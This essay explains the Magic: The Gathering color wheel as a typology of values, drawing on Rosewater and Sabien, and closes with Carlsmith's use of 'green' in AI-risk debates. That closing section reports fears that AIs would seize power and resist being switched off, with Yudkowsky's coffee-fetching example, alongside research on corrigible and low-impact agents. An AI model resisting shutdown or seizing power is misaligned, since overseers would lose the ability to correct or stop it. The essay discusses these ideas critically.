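# The Magic: The Gathering color wheel as a typology of values and temperament

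## What are Magic's five colors, and how did they become a way to talk about values?

The color wheel, or color pie, organizes the fantasy card game *Magic: The Gathering* around a ring of five colors, in the order white, blue, black, red and green. Each color stands for a kind of magic and for an outlook, which combines a goal with a way of pursuing it. Writers have borrowed the wheel as a typology to describe real people, institutions and arguments. One widely read version is Duncan Sabien's essay *The MTG Color Wheel (& Humanity)*. Sabien is part of the rationalist community, a loose network around the forum LessWrong whose members try to reason and decide better. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later used green to criticize habits of thought in that community and related ones.

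According to *Color*, an article in a wiki about Magic, the game's designer, Richard Garfield, had already used the five colors in several earlier designs and took his inspiration from Lyndon Hardy's fantasy novel *Master of the Five Magics*. In Magic, each color has some powers and lacks others, so no deck can do everything and players end up with different strategies. At first the designers assigned colors to cards by intuition. Mark Rosewater, then a designer and now the head designer, led an effort in the late 1990s to settle which color could do what, and another around 2000 to work out what each color stood for.

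The five colors came from game design, not from a study of people. Garfield needed factions that would be fun to play, and Rosewater and his colleagues later gave them convincing motives. This origin probably explains why every color has a characteristic failing, since a color without weaknesses would have wrecked the game.

Rosewater has explained those motives since 2002, mostly in a weekly column for the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast. In *It's Not Easy Being Green* (2002), the first of his columns on a single color, he called the wheel "the heart of Magic". He asked the same six questions about each color in turn and went through them again in 2015. *In the Black Revisited* lists them as the color's end goal, the means it uses, what it cares about, what it despises, why it has the allies and enemies it has, and where it is strong and weak. Rosewater also used examples from outside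 the game, asking in *Pie Fights* (2016) whether a seat-belt law curtails liberties or saves lives. By the time Sabien wrote, Rosewater had already partly extended the colors from cards to values.

### The five definitions

Rosewater's first two questions define each color by a goal and a method. The table shows his wording, which *Color* takes from a December 2025 podcast, next to Sabien's.

| Color | Rosewater | Sabien |
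|---|---|---|
| White | Peace through structure | Peace through order |
| Blue | Perfection through knowledge | Perfection through knowledge |
| Black | Power through opportunity | Satisfaction through ruthlessness |
| Red | Freedom through action | Freedom through action |
| Green | Growth through acceptance | Harmony through acceptance |

Both men write about the colors as if they were people, so "White wants peace" means that a character, or a person in a certain frame of mind, wants peace. The color names don't refer to race, though they can sound as if they do. For that reason, one parent on the community weblog MetaFilter, who was teaching the game to a seven-year-old, had held off on using the colors to describe behavior.

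**White**'s premise is that most suffering is avoidable. In *My Words: White* (2025), part of a series in which each color speaks in the first person, Rosewater uses the example of hunger. There is enough food for everyone, and people starve because other people put something else first. The remedy is to teach everyone to ask what the group needs, using morality to counter selfishness and law to counter recklessness. In Sabien's version, someone acting from white makes decisions by asking what the right thing to do is, and looks to a moral or cultural framework for the answer. One of his examples is Javert, the policeman in *Les Misérables*. A society with too much white becomes rigid. People keep performing rituals whose purpose they have forgotten, and they see anything that doesn't fit the scheme as a threat.

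The **blue** view of human nature, Rosewater writes in *My Words: Blue* (2025), is that people start life as blank slates and can become whoever they decide to be, given enough education, experience and good tools. In his example, the blue way to plan a vacation is to decide how far to drive, list every site within that radius, rank them and study the best few, because someone who just gets in the car will almost never find the best spot. Blue people ask which course of action makes the most sense, and Sabien names Spock from *Star Trek* as a classic case. People who are too blue dismiss whatever they can't measure or explain. Under strain, blue people fiddle with small puzzles to avoid the big one.

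The line between white and blue drew an early objection. A commenter in MetaFilter's *welcome to WUBRG* (2018) asked how anything could be right and yet not make sense, since working out what is sensible already depends on some set of values. Another replied that white can take its axioms on faith, while blue has to rebuild everything from first principles. On this view, white refrains from murder because murder is wrong, and blue refrains because murder would undermine the social contract. The objector answered that wanting to preserve the social contract is a value too. That is correct, so "blue thinks, white moralizes" describes the difference poorly. The definitions still work if they describe whether a person looks for answers in a shared code (white) or in their own analysis (blue).

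Rosewater and Sabien differ on the goal of **black**. For Rosewater, it has been power for two decades. *In the Black* (2004) measures black's success by the ability to do whatever you wish, and *Pretty Sneaky, Sis* (2005) calls black's goal omnipotence and blue's omniscience. According to *My Words: Black* (2025), people should aim to be able to do anything they want, which others may call success or personal growth but black calls power. Sabien makes satisfaction the goal and power a means to it. He writes that someone acting from black wants power so that they can act on their preferences at any time.

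Sabien and Rosewater differ less than their slogans suggest, because both understand power as being able to get what you want. Their definitions differ for a person who wants little and has it. By Sabien's definition, that person has reached the goal, but Rosewater's also requires that they be able to get whatever they might want next. Sabien's version is easier to find in ordinary people, few of whom want omnipotence. He describes the method more harshly than Rosewater, whose "opportunity" means taking the chances that other people pass up out of fear or scruple, although Rosewater also uses the word "ruthless" freely.

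Some Magic players still thought Sabien was too kind to black. One commenter on MetaFilter complained that he had warped the wheel to fit human relationships, because black in the game is exploitation, torture and zombie armies. Another answered that this was true of the cards but not of the designers' essays, in which Rosewater says outright that black need not be evil. The second commenter is right about the history. *Pie Fights* already makes the respectable case for black, which is that nobody is better placed to look after your interests than you are, so if everyone looks after their own, everyone has somebody looking out for them. It also makes the less respectable claim that those who fail deserve their fate.

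Black centers on the question "what's best for me?" Sabien's sympathetic example is Han Solo in the first *Star Wars* film, and his villainous example is Cersei Lannister from *Game of Thrones*. People who take black to excess refuse to cooperate unless they can see an immediate benefit, which drives away others who would have helped them.

In **red**'s philosophy, as Rosewater describes it in *Pie Fights*, the meaning of life is already settled: your feelings tell you what you need, and other people's mistake is to ignore them. He adds that this doesn't mean solitude, since red people form fierce and loyal bonds. They choose by asking what they feel like doing, or which path seems most alive. Sabien names both Romeo and Juliet as examples. With too much red, no one can rely on anyone. He describes someone who can't marry because marriage would close off other futures, and who lashes out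 when hurt, then defends whatever they did by saying it came from the heart.

**Green**, according to Rosewater, is the only color whose adherents don't want to improve the world, because they think it is already as it should be. They believe each person is born with a role and does best to find and fill it. Sabien links this outlook to Chesterton's Fence, the principle that you should not tear down a fence until you know why someone built it. Green's adherents ask how people usually do things and what the established wisdom is. Yoda is an example of a green character. In excess, green makes people dangerously passive. They refuse to prepare for a change anyone could see coming, and may even sabotage those who try.

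Green's goal has also been the hardest to define. *Pie Fights* first gives it as acceptance and later as growth. A year earlier, in *It's Not Easy Being Green Revisited* (2015), Rosewater said that green had changed more than any other color since his first round of columns. Sabien's "harmony" sounds fairly restful, while "growth" leaves room for appetite and predators. A reader on MetaFilter protested that Sabien had left out nature "red in tooth and claw" and described something closer to green mixed with white. That is a fair criticism of his definition, but less so of his examples, which in the revised essay include the feral Wolverine from *X-Men*. People who take green to mean harmony rather than growth will hear it as advice to leave things alone.

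### From a design column to an essay

Sabien says he got most of his understanding of the colors from Rosewater's blog, where Rosewater often sorts fictional characters by color. When he came across the system, he was a quarter of the way through writing a novel and had been stuck for almost a year. He sorted his own characters. Two important ones were easy, but he had no idea what color his protagonist was. After an hour he settled on green and blue, and over the next two days he wrote thirty pages.

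Sabien's essay was on Medium by April 4, 2018, when MetaFilter began discussing it. On LessWrong it started a long comment thread in which many readers named their own colors, then argued about which ones fit their community. Medium later put the essay behind a paywall without Sabien's permission, by which time it had 19,000 claps, the site's version of likes. He reposted it on Substack under its present title, with small corrections and about 7 percent new material.

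Sabien's wording now circulates in the rationalist community without Rosewater's. The LessWrong post *MTG colour wheel applied to politics* (2025) restates Sabien's five pairs, including the terms "satisfaction" and "harmony", before turning to political ideologies. Others have connected the game to values in a different way. In *Yorke on Games #30*, a column on a Magic retailer's website, Yorke argues that we can learn as much from the wheel about life in this world as about battles on imaginary planes. He reads it as a picture of value pluralism, the view that there are several real goods and that they conflict.

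### What Sabien claims for the wheel

Sabien offers the wheel as a useful simplification, not as a finding of psychology. He calls it an intuition pump, a device for prompting ideas, and says it is richer than other popular "wrong-but-usefuls" such as the Enneagram, which has nine personality types, and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which has sixteen. He gives a loose reason, that Magic's designers built the colors to resonate as archetypes, but he has no data for the ranking and doesn't claim to. He writes that learning the wheel gives him no new information but gets him to a hypothesis faster.

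He applies it to goals, projects, organizations and single sentences as well as personality. His typical white organization is a church, his blue one is a university or research lab, and his black one is a hedge fund or startup.

The original essay carried the label "fake framework", and MetaFilter readers argued about the word "fake". One said that a framework is either useful or it isn't, so calling it fake adds nothing. Another took the word as a reminder that not everyone fits the boxes, and the first commenter liked the label better for that reason. The reminder is useful, but the essay also makes a claim about real people that could be false. Sabien says that one red trait is decent circumstantial evidence of others. If impulsive people turned out to be no more candid or loyal than anyone else, the label "red" would lead to bad predictions, even among people who don't take the framework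 too seriously.

His other main claim is that the colors describe goals and means, so no color is good or evil in itself, and most feelings and virtues can appear under any of them. Two people may be equally polite, one acting from white because courtesy is good for everyone, the other from black because it benefits them. If two people feel equally strongly, the one acting from red will follow the feeling, while the one acting from blue will investigate it. So you can't tell which color a single act comes from without knowing the reason behind it.

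Sabien doesn't always follow this himself. In his long lists of words associated with each color, he puts "compassion" and "kindness" under white and "malicious" under black. But later in the same essay, he uses compassion as an example of a trait that any color can show. The goals and methods are therefore a better guide than the lists to how he intends the wheel to be used.

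## How does the wheel relate the colors, and how is it used on real people?

The five colors make ten pairs, five allied and five opposed. Each color's allies are its two neighbors on the ring, and its enemies are the two colors across from it. Any two allies have exactly one enemy in common (for white and blue it is red), and any two enemies have exactly one ally in common. Rosewater and Sabien both use these shared enemies and allies to work out where the colors in each pair agree and disagree. The pattern only works this neatly with five colors; on a ring of four, neighbors would have no common enemy.

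### The five conflicts

In earlier versions of his essay, Sabien gave each conflict between enemy colors a single name, such as "order versus chaos". Readers pointed out that using that name already sides with order, just as calling guerrillas "terrorists" or "freedom fighters" takes a side. He now names each conflict three times, once from each side and once as neutrally as he can.

| Conflict | As the first color's side puts it | As the second color's side puts it | Neutral name |
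|---|---|---|---|
| White and black | Good vs. evil | Individualism vs. codependency | The good of the group vs. the good of the individual |
| Black and green | Pragmatism vs. waste | Preservation vs. exploitation | Take it or leave it |
| Green and blue | Equilibrium vs. destabilization | Complacency vs. optimization | Nature vs. nurture |
| Blue and red | Clear thinking vs. short-sighted reacting | Warm aliveness vs. cold heartlessness | Reason vs. emotion |
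| Red and white | Freedom vs. constraint | Chaos vs. order | Structure vs. flexibility |

Rosewater had done much the same in *Pie Fights*. He headed the conflict between red and white "Freedom vs. Security", and described it as "democracy versus fascism" from red's side and "order versus chaos" from white's.

White and black disagree about whether individuals exist to serve the group or the group exists to serve them. Sabien refers to the stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters who all cooperate catch a stag, while a hunter who goes off alone is sure of a rabbit but spoils the hunt for the rest. Someone acting from white treats hunting the stag as the default and sees anyone who leaves to chase rabbits as betraying the others. Someone acting from black treats hunting rabbits as the default and waits for the group to show that joining is worth it. The two could agree on every fact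 about the hunt and still disagree about whether leaving or joining needs to be justified.

The conflict between black and green is about what to do with the world as you find it. Given the same piece of land, someone aligned with black might dig a strip mine, while someone aligned with green might open an animal sanctuary. Sabien calls this conflict "take it or leave it", a phrase taken from *Ishmael*, a book by Daniel Quinn that presents it from the green perspective. Rosewater calls it "free will versus destiny", which applies the conflict to a person's own life instead of the land.

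Green and blue people can agree that a forest or an economy is subtle and interconnected, but green people conclude that they should leave it alone, and blue people that they should study it harder. Blue and red people disagree about how to choose. Red people complain that careful thinkers keep deliberating and never act. Red and white differ over commitment. People acting from white want the small sacrifices that let others rely on them, while red people suspect that a promise will one day oblige them to pretend to want something they no longer want.

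Sabien suggests using the five conflicts to find your own colors. If you can't take a side, he says, you probably have about equally strong, or equally weak, ties to both. He doesn't mention that the two things might not conflict. One LessWrong commenter, who identified as blue, black and red, had never seen reason and emotion as really opposed, and saw structure versus spontaneity as a tradeoff that depends on circumstances.

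### What allies share and where they part

The first of two rules for allied pairs is that allies share the values that set them against their common enemy. White and green are both enemies of black, and people acting from either color see black as selfish and short-sighted. White and green therefore share a belief in community and in making sacrifices for things larger than yourself.

According to the second rule, allies disagree in a way that echoes the conflict between their other allies. Green's other ally is red (emotion) and white's is blue (reason), and red and blue are enemies. So green and white differ a little as emotion and reason do. Order matters in both colors, but someone acting from green expects it to grow by itself, while someone acting from white thinks somebody has to design and impose it.

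Rosewater's *Thank You for Being a Friend* (2017) set out both rules and applied them to all five allied pairs. He and Sabien use different words for what each pair shares, but the meanings are close. Sabien's "growth mindset" is the belief that your origins don't fix what you can become.

| Allied pair | Common enemy | Shared value, in Rosewater's word | Shared value, in Sabien's word | Whose quarrel they echo |
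|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and blue | Red | Restraint | Design | Green and black |
| Blue and black | Green | Choice | Growth mindset | White and red |
| Black and red | White | Individualism | Independence | Blue and green |
| Red and green | Blue | Intuition | Authenticity | Black and white |
| Green and white | Black | Responsibility | Community | Red and blue |

The second rule can produce different answers for the same pair of colors. For black and red, Rosewater finds a disagreement about nature and nurture. Black people think they can make themselves into anything, while red people think they must accept the impulses they were born with. Sabien starts from the same two outside colors but finds a disagreement about honesty, with black leaning toward blue's trickery and red toward green's guilelessness. Both readings are plausible, so the rule is more a prompt for a writer than a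 derivation, and always being able to find an echo is not much evidence that the ring matches anything in people.

### Mixing colors

Enemy colors can also combine in one person, but here there is no rule for working out the result. Sabien proposes that blue and red make creativity, red and white heroism, and green and blue truth seeking. Black and green make what he calls profanity, an outlook in which nothing is sacred or clean and life comes out of rot. White and black make tribalism, and his main example of it is the gangsters of *The Godfather*, who keep a strict code of honor among themselves but do almost anything they like to outsiders.

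When a person combines two colors, one can supply the goals and the other the methods. Rorschach, the vigilante in the comic *Watchmen*, uses black methods for white ends, pursuing justice ruthlessly. Machiavelli does the reverse, using white methods, the tools of order, for black ends. Sabien adds the Batman villain Two-Face, who switches between pure white and pure black instead of blending them. So "white and black" describes at least three quite different people, and the label alone doesn't distinguish them.

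One reader of the essay on Substack thought "conviction" was a better name for the white-black pair than "tribalism". The reader meant the belief that you know better than other people what is good, even what is good for them, and argued that Rorschach is loyal to a moral principle and not to any group. That is right about Rorschach, but "conviction" fits Machiavelli poorly, because a ruler can use law and order to stay in power without believing in any cause. Sabien says that "tribalism" describes white and black but isn't the essence of the pair.

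People can also have three colors. To describe a balanced trio, Sabien adds up its three pairs and then subtracts what the two missing colors share. He describes himself as green and blue with a strong splash of red. By his method, such a person would care about truth, creativity and authenticity, and would have little of the tribal feeling that the missing colors, white and black, share.

Sabien thinks the wheel starts to become less useful when a label includes more than three colors. Everyone has all five colors to some degree and can act from any of them when necessary. A label describes the colors a person usually acts from, and it is useful because it leads you to expect some things and not others. Calling someone white, blue, red and green rules out very little. "Everything but black" could still be informative about a person with no selfish streak, but he says that people who draw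 equally on four or five colors are rare.

### The depressed friend

Sabien's fullest example of using the wheel on a real person concerns a friend with serious depression who often had suicidal thoughts. Several mutual acquaintances had tried to help by encouraging the friend to exercise regularly and to eat and sleep better, trying to schedule regular visits, and asking for a commitment to call if things got especially bad. Each attempt seemed to make matters worse, and the friend grew frustrated and explosive.

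Sabien already thought of this friend as red. With that in mind, he noticed that all the offers of help had been white, made up of schedules, routines and obligations. If the friend was red, each new offer would feel like another bar on a cage. He drove to the friend's house, told them to get in the car and set off without a destination. When the friend asked where they were going, he said it didn't matter and asked whether they wanted to go anywhere in particular. After a silence, the friend chose the beach. Sabien writes that it was a good day, though it didn't fix everything.

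Earlier acquaintance suggests that the friend is red, and red people resent white structure. The failed attempts all involved white structure, so help without it should go better. The guess came before the drive, and the drive could have gone badly, so the story is more than an explanation made up afterward. Still, a good day is evidence that the friend is red only to the extent that a friend of another color would have been less likely to have one.

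Almost anyone might have enjoyed the trip to the beach. Tilden, Bond and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Three Types of Activities on Improving Mood and Enjoyment*, asked people recruited online to look back over a week and record what they had done and how much they had enjoyed each day. People enjoyed a day more if it included something pleasant, something meaningful or something they could practice and get better at, but the benefit did not carry over to the next day. These findings fit the beach trip rather well, although the study relied on memory and many of the participants had few or no symptoms of depression.

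There is also some evidence from people diagnosed with depression. Behavioral activation is a treatment that gets them to do more things they find rewarding. *Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression* pools six randomized trials and finds a small benefit when people without professional training deliver it, though the evidence is of low quality. But activity can't be the whole explanation. If doing things with people were all that mattered, the earlier attempts with exercise and visits should have helped too.

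A better rival explanation is that the friend disliked being managed. Psychologists call a strong tendency to resist direction reactance. In *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, Beutler, Edwards and Someah (2018) combined 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients and found that highly reactant patients did better with reflective, nondirective therapists than with directive ones. The difference was large, about 0.8 standard deviations. Patients who didn't mind direction did somewhat better with more of it, but this effect was smaller.

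This supports Sabien's practical lesson that the same help can suit one person and hurt another, but not the classification as red. Reactance is a single trait, while "red" also implies passion, candor, loyalty and a taste for adventure, which the events at the beach didn't test. Disliking instructions is also not a strong sign of a type. In *Intrusive social support among Black and White individuals with type 2 diabetes*, an interview study, participants generally disliked being told what to do by people close to them, even if they found the advice helpful.

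The change may also have come from asking the friend where to go. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (2018) draws on 53 studies with more than 16,000 clients. Clients who got the kind of therapy they preferred did modestly better, by 0.28 standard deviations, and were less likely to drop out. Sabien ordered his friend into the car, a highly directive start, and only then let the friend choose. If the choice is what helped, Sabien could have offered it without the wheel by asking at the start what the friend wanted.

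Ordinary psychological terms can also describe the failed attempts. *How Do People Experience and Respond to Social Control From Their Partner?* distinguishes social control, which tries to regulate someone's health behavior, from social support, which tries to make a hard situation easier. The exercise, meals and sleep were control, and the drive was closer to support. The commitment to call was meant instead to keep the friend safe at the worst moments, and a good day at the beach is no reason to give it up.

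The story is decent evidence that the wheel helped Sabien notice a pattern that others had missed, but very weak evidence that his friend belonged to a kind of person called red. Sabien describes one guess that worked and doesn't say how many didn't. He also makes testable predictions about depressed people of the other color types. He expects the white type to want the routines and the agreement to call, the blue type to want to talk it through and find out exactly what is wrong, the black type to want to act and regain control, and the green type to look for a way to make peace with what can't change.

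### Five ideas of winning

Sabien concludes from the example that all these ways of being are fine, but they are different. People who forget this misread each other. Someone who is blue and green and assumes everyone else is too will wonder why other people keep getting things wrong and don't notice. Someone whose only color is black will see schemes everywhere and may mistake sincerity for manipulation.

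Victory and defeat feel different depending on which color a person is acting from. For white, victory feels like a clean wind on a high plain, and defeat like watching great monuments crumble. For blue, victory feels like fitting the last piece into a puzzle, and defeat like permanent fog. For black, victory feels like the weight of a bag of gold, and defeat like aging or prison. For red, victory feels like reaching a summit, and defeat is gray and quiet, with nothing left to love or do. For green, victory feels like being a tired general going home to his farm, and defeat like being cut off from family and tribe.

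Too much of any color causes its own kind of failure, and Sabien thinks a world also suffers when a color is missing. Without white, people couldn't count on others to drive on the same side of the road. In a world without black, nobody strongly wants anything for themselves, though such a world looks pleasant at first. In a world without green, bold plans keep failing, and people notice slow disasters too late.

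Yorke finds value pluralism in the wheel. He compares life to a blanket too short to cover both your chest and your feet. He quotes Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher best known for the idea, who said in an address printed in The New York Review of Books in 1988 that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together." One of Berlin's examples is the conflict between spontaneity and organized planning, which on the wheel would be red against white and blue. Berlin denied that this was relativism, arguing that we can understand other people's values as real values and still condemn them.

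Describing moral outlooks as colors also gave some readers a new way to express disagreement. The LessWrong commenter who doubted the conflict between reason and emotion had often clashed with others in the community over what the commenter now called white. The disagreement had been hard to explain because most moral words already have white connotations, and "I hate goodness" sounds absurd. The commenter disliked white's high-mindedness and formality, which felt "dead and tyrannical" next to life, freedom and even greed. A second commenter felt the same discomfort with moral claims that people around them treated as obviously good.

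The word "white" let the first commenter object to a style of morality without seeming to object to kindness or fairness. But the word isn't neutral, because calling a moral demand white treats it as coming from one of five legitimate outlooks, and the person making the demand may not accept that. From white's point of view, the conflict with black is between good and evil. Someone who holds that view will hear "that's very white of you" as a way to avoid asking whether the demand is right.

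## What does Carlsmith use green to say about AI risk?

In *On green* (March 2024), Carlsmith worries that many of the people who think hardest about AI are so opposed to green that they can't see what it might have right, which he calls green-blindness. The essay is part of a series called *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, about how to treat beings whose values differ from ours, including AIs, and how far anyone should try to control the future. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work people can.

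Carlsmith doesn't play Magic and knows the wheel mainly through Sabien. He gives four of the colors one word each: morality for white, knowledge for blue, power for black and passion for red. He has no single word for green. He acknowledges that his colors differ slightly from Sabien's, since he makes peace less central to white and doesn't think people who fit the color black necessarily seek satisfaction. His word for black, power, is also the goal Rosewater gives that color. It suits a discussion of AI risk because an AI could gather power whatever its aims, while "satisfaction" is an odd thing to attribute to a machine.

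A friend of Carlsmith's objected to making white the color of morality, since people of every color presumably think they are acting morally. Carlsmith replied only that she was wrong about the other colors. He seems right about black, whose adherents, in Sabien's account, don't think morality is real. His reply is less clearly right about green, which he goes on to explain partly in terms of respect.

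Carlsmith associates green with nature, health, tradition and the films of Hayao Miyazaki, but above all with yin. In an October 2024 Stanford lecture on the series, he explained that he uses "yang" to mean acting, doing and controlling, and "yin" to mean receiving and letting go. He warned that he was ignoring much of what the two words traditionally mean.

### A mistrust of Nature and of minds

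Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Carlsmith says effective altruists and rationalists have paid more attention to AI risk than any other ideological community. Neither he nor Sabien, in *The MTG Color Wheel (& Humanity)*, finds any green in either group.

| | Sabien | Carlsmith, on typical motives | Carlsmith, on philosophical foundations |
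|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | White and blue, reaching out to red and black | White, blue and black | Blue, therefore white |
| Rationalism | Blue and black for LessWrong, white and blue for "rationality techniques" | Blue and black | Red, therefore black, therefore blue |

Sabien and Carlsmith differ most over black's place in effective altruism. Sabien thinks the movement merely reaches out to black, by appealing to people's long-term self-interest, while Carlsmith counts black among its main colors. They probably disagree because they define black differently, since someone who seeks money and influence to help strangers wants power but isn't selfish.

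The last column comes from the next essay in the series, *On attunement*, where Carlsmith asks what each group thinks its goals rest on. His model for rationalism is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularize the idea that AI could destroy humanity. In Yudkowsky's view, people's ultimate goals come from whatever they happen to care about, which corresponds to red. Power helps people achieve those goals, and knowledge gives them power. Many of effective altruism's founding philosophers believe instead that there are moral facts to discover, so for them morality rests on knowledge.

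Carlsmith traces the lack of green to what he calls deep atheism. A deep atheist believes that no perfect being underlies reality, so Nature is indifferent to us, and that minds don't come to share the same values as they get smarter. Improving a chess engine, for example, makes it better at chess but doesn't give it the goal of helping the meek. A deep atheist therefore trusts neither Nature nor intelligence to produce good results.

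This mistrust pushes people toward yang, because you can only let things take their course if you trust whatever will then shape them. Carlsmith told the Stanford class that most ways of arranging the matter in a room are worthless, so on this view a good future needs someone with the right values to steer toward it. He stressed that this was an intuition and not a tight argument. He also pointed out that the same reasoning applies between humans. You might have to fear a superintelligent version of your own mother if small differences in values become enormous once someone has the power to rearrange the universe.

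People can worry about AI without accepting any of this. Carlsmith told the class that people of nearly every philosophy don't want AI to kill them, and that the problem is mostly technical.

### Ogion and the Lord of Dark

To a deep atheist, green looks like a mistake. Carlsmith lists the atheist's complaints: green people tell everyone to accept death and the suffering of wild animals, they were wrong about economic growth and nuclear power, and they can't easily explain why curing cancer is fine but curing death is not.

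Carlsmith contrasts two wizards to show what is at stake. Ogion, in Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, once stopped an earthquake with his words, but he lives in the forest with his goats and uses hardly any magic. He gets wet when it rains instead of turning the rain aside as other wizards do. His apprentice wants to learn spells, but Ogion teaches him the names of herbs. Teachers at the apprentice's next school explain this restraint by saying that the world is in balance, and that a wizard must not change even a pebble until he knows what good and evil will follow.

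Yudkowsky's short story *The Sword of the Good* (2009) seems to answer Le Guin directly. A wizard warns the hero that the Lord of Dark means to destroy the Equilibrium and rule everything. When they meet, the Lord of Dark tells the hero that wizards say "Equilibrium" when some people live in castles and others starve, and only when they don't want to bother helping. His spell would let him remake reality and bring back many of the dead. It requires sacrificing a wizard, so the hero kills the one who warned him. Then he hands the Lord of Dark a sword that kills anyone whose intentions are bad. The Lord of Dark survives, and the hero waits for the spell to work.

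Carlsmith partly agrees with the Lord of Dark. Le Guin's utopia is a society with a modest standard of living that has learned not to destroy itself, and Carlsmith wants people to aim much higher. But he reads the spell as a metaphor for AGI, and he worries that the hero has given unlimited power to someone who answers to nobody. The hero relied on good intentions, and he killed a man without asking whether there was another way. Carlsmith allows that Yudkowsky may have wanted readers to have these doubts. Yudkowsky urges more caution elsewhere in his fiction, and he now opposes rushing to build AGI.

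The story is a good warning, but it isn't clear that only someone aligned with green would give it. Someone aligned with white could object to the killing and to the lack of any law binding the Lord of Dark, and someone aligned with blue could object that nobody has checked what the spell does.

### Is the feared AI short of green?

Yudkowsky rejects Ogion's outlook, but his fears about AI somewhat resemble it. He expects AIs to seize power and use it to push the universe to some extreme, destroying everything people value in the process. Carlsmith says such an AI is too black and too blue. He compares it to an invasive species that overruns an ecosystem and leaves a monoculture. He acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since humans are an invasive species too, and people who worry about AI have not usually cared about preserving the existing ecosystem for its own sake.

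Some AI safety researchers have tried to describe a powerful system that would not behave this way. A soft optimizer would aim for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. A low-impact agent would do its job and change little else, and a corrigible agent would let people correct it or switch it off. Carlsmith sees this work as an attempt to formalize the kind of green that people want from AI. He notes that another writer on AI, Scott Garrabrant, had already called such concepts green.

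Yudkowsky has largely given up on this research. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist being switched off. An AI sent to fetch coffee, for example, can't fetch it once it is off. He compares making a highly intelligent system corrigible to teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic to make an exception and believe that 222 + 222 = 555. His institute, MIRI, tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down.

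Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky treats MIRI's failure as stronger evidence than it is. He accepts that what people want here may not be coherent, but he thinks the trouble could also lie in a style of philosophy that leaves out green. If so, learning to see green could help with AI safety.

That is the essay's most practical claim, and Carlsmith does little to support it. He gives no example of a technical idea that came from taking green seriously. The green he describes in the rest of the essay, such as awe in front of an old tree, is also very different from a willingness to be shut down. An AI could let people switch it off without any feeling for Nature, and one with a strong feeling for Nature might resist being switched off if the people in charge were clearing a forest.

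### Three outside readings

People who favor other colors can understand green in their own terms. In blue terms, it is a warning against ignorance, because ecosystems are complicated and people who want to redesign them to spare wild animals probably don't know enough. In white terms, it is a reminder to respect the rights and interests of other creatures. In black terms, it is advice to the weak not to waste effort on things they can't change, such as the eventual heat death of the universe.

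Carlsmith accepts all three readings as part of green. But if green were only these, it would matter less as people gained knowledge and power, and Yudkowsky expects AGI to bring huge amounts of both. Carlsmith suspects that people with that much power would need green more, so he has to find something in green that the three readings leave out.

Carlsmith thinks the white reading misses **respect**. He imagines someone casually cutting down a giant, ancient redwood for lumber, finds this repugnant, and tries the usual explanations for why. The forest might yield a vaccine, but he doubts that this is why people join the Sierra Club. Other people may love the tree, but that doesn't explain why they love it. Appealing to the animals that live around it raises awkward questions about how much wild animals suffer. The tree doesn't seem to be conscious, and talk of its rights sounds strained.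 He still feels that people owe the tree respect, though he concedes that the feeling may be confused, since it favors living things that are big, old and charismatic.

One of Carlsmith's readers on Substack suggested frugality as another green value. On this view, a small group could cut down one redwood to build their village, but it would be wrong to take more than they need. Frugality explains why the word "casually" matters so much in the example, but not why a redwood deserves more restraint than a young pine.

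Carlsmith extends this respect to superintelligent beings. He imagines meeting an emissary, billions of years old, from a civilization far beyond ours. He thinks you should be afraid of it and ask what it wants and what you owe it, but also approach it as a good child approaches adults, ready to learn and still willing to stand your ground. He acknowledges that it might eat you, and he would reserve his regard for beings that meet some moral standard, though they needn't share our values. You would still have to judge whether a being far cleverer than you meets that standard.

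The black reading misses joy. Someone with black's temperament puts up with what they can't control, but people often enjoy it. Carlsmith's examples are love, conversation, surfing and dancing with a partner who leads well. He concludes that AI could spoil the future by giving people so much control that nothing is left to surprise them, which is the reverse of the usual fear. Love, for example, might not be the same if you could design your lover. He still expects a good future to be far better than the present, and hopes it can keep these pleasures.

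Carlsmith doesn't conclude that designers should leave an AI's values to chance. He likes an old defense of God's goodness, in which God gave up full control so that his creatures could love him freely. But he says that an AI's designers don't have this option, because if they don't shape its values, some other process will.

### Attunement

Carlsmith finds the blue reading the most convincing and gives it its own essay. He says it misses attunement, which he describes as "a kind of meaning-laden receptivity to the world." The novelist Zadie Smith, for instance, hated Joni Mitchell's music for much of her life. One day her husband played it in the car on the way to the ruins of Tintern Abbey. She disliked it as usual, but after she got out and stood in the sunlight looking at the green hills, she found herself humming. Afterward the same songs made her cry uncontrollably.

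The music hadn't changed, and she doesn't seem to have changed her mind because she learned more facts about it. Carlsmith says this is typical. Attunement feels less like forming a new belief than like realizing the importance of something you already knew. He also distinguishes it from strong passions such as hunger, lust and fear, which are often more intense but which he trusts far less when he decides what to do with his life. He thinks attunement helps with choosing ultimate goals, and that Yudkowsky's kind of rationality handles this badly. He writes that much of his own moral effort is a response to what he has seen through attunement.

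One of Carlsmith's friends leans toward moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants. The friend fears that people who see every mind as chasing arbitrary preferences will build AIs that chase arbitrary preferences, and that nobody will look for what is truly good. Carlsmith thinks the friend is too confident about moral realism, but he shares a version of the worry. He thinks that even if values come from us, we could end up with a future in which nobody is open to the world as Smith was at Tintern Abbey.

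Carlsmith's account of attunement has a gap, because people can feel that they have seen something of great importance when they haven't, including people who join cruel causes. He says that attunement without knowledge isn't real attunement, which guards against mistakes of fact but not against caring deeply about something bad. He also grants that attunement may turn out to be a combination of blue and red, and that it probably doesn't shape everyone's core values.

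### Carlsmith's doubts about green

Carlsmith calls passivity one of his big problems with green, and he also worries about complacency and a bias toward the status quo. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that just because his Oxford college already existed and was valuable, there was some reason not to replace it with something better. Carlsmith would often replace it, after considering the drawbacks and the wishes of people attached to the old thing. He guesses that much of the future's value lies in radical change, and that the wrong sort of green could lead people catastrophically astray.

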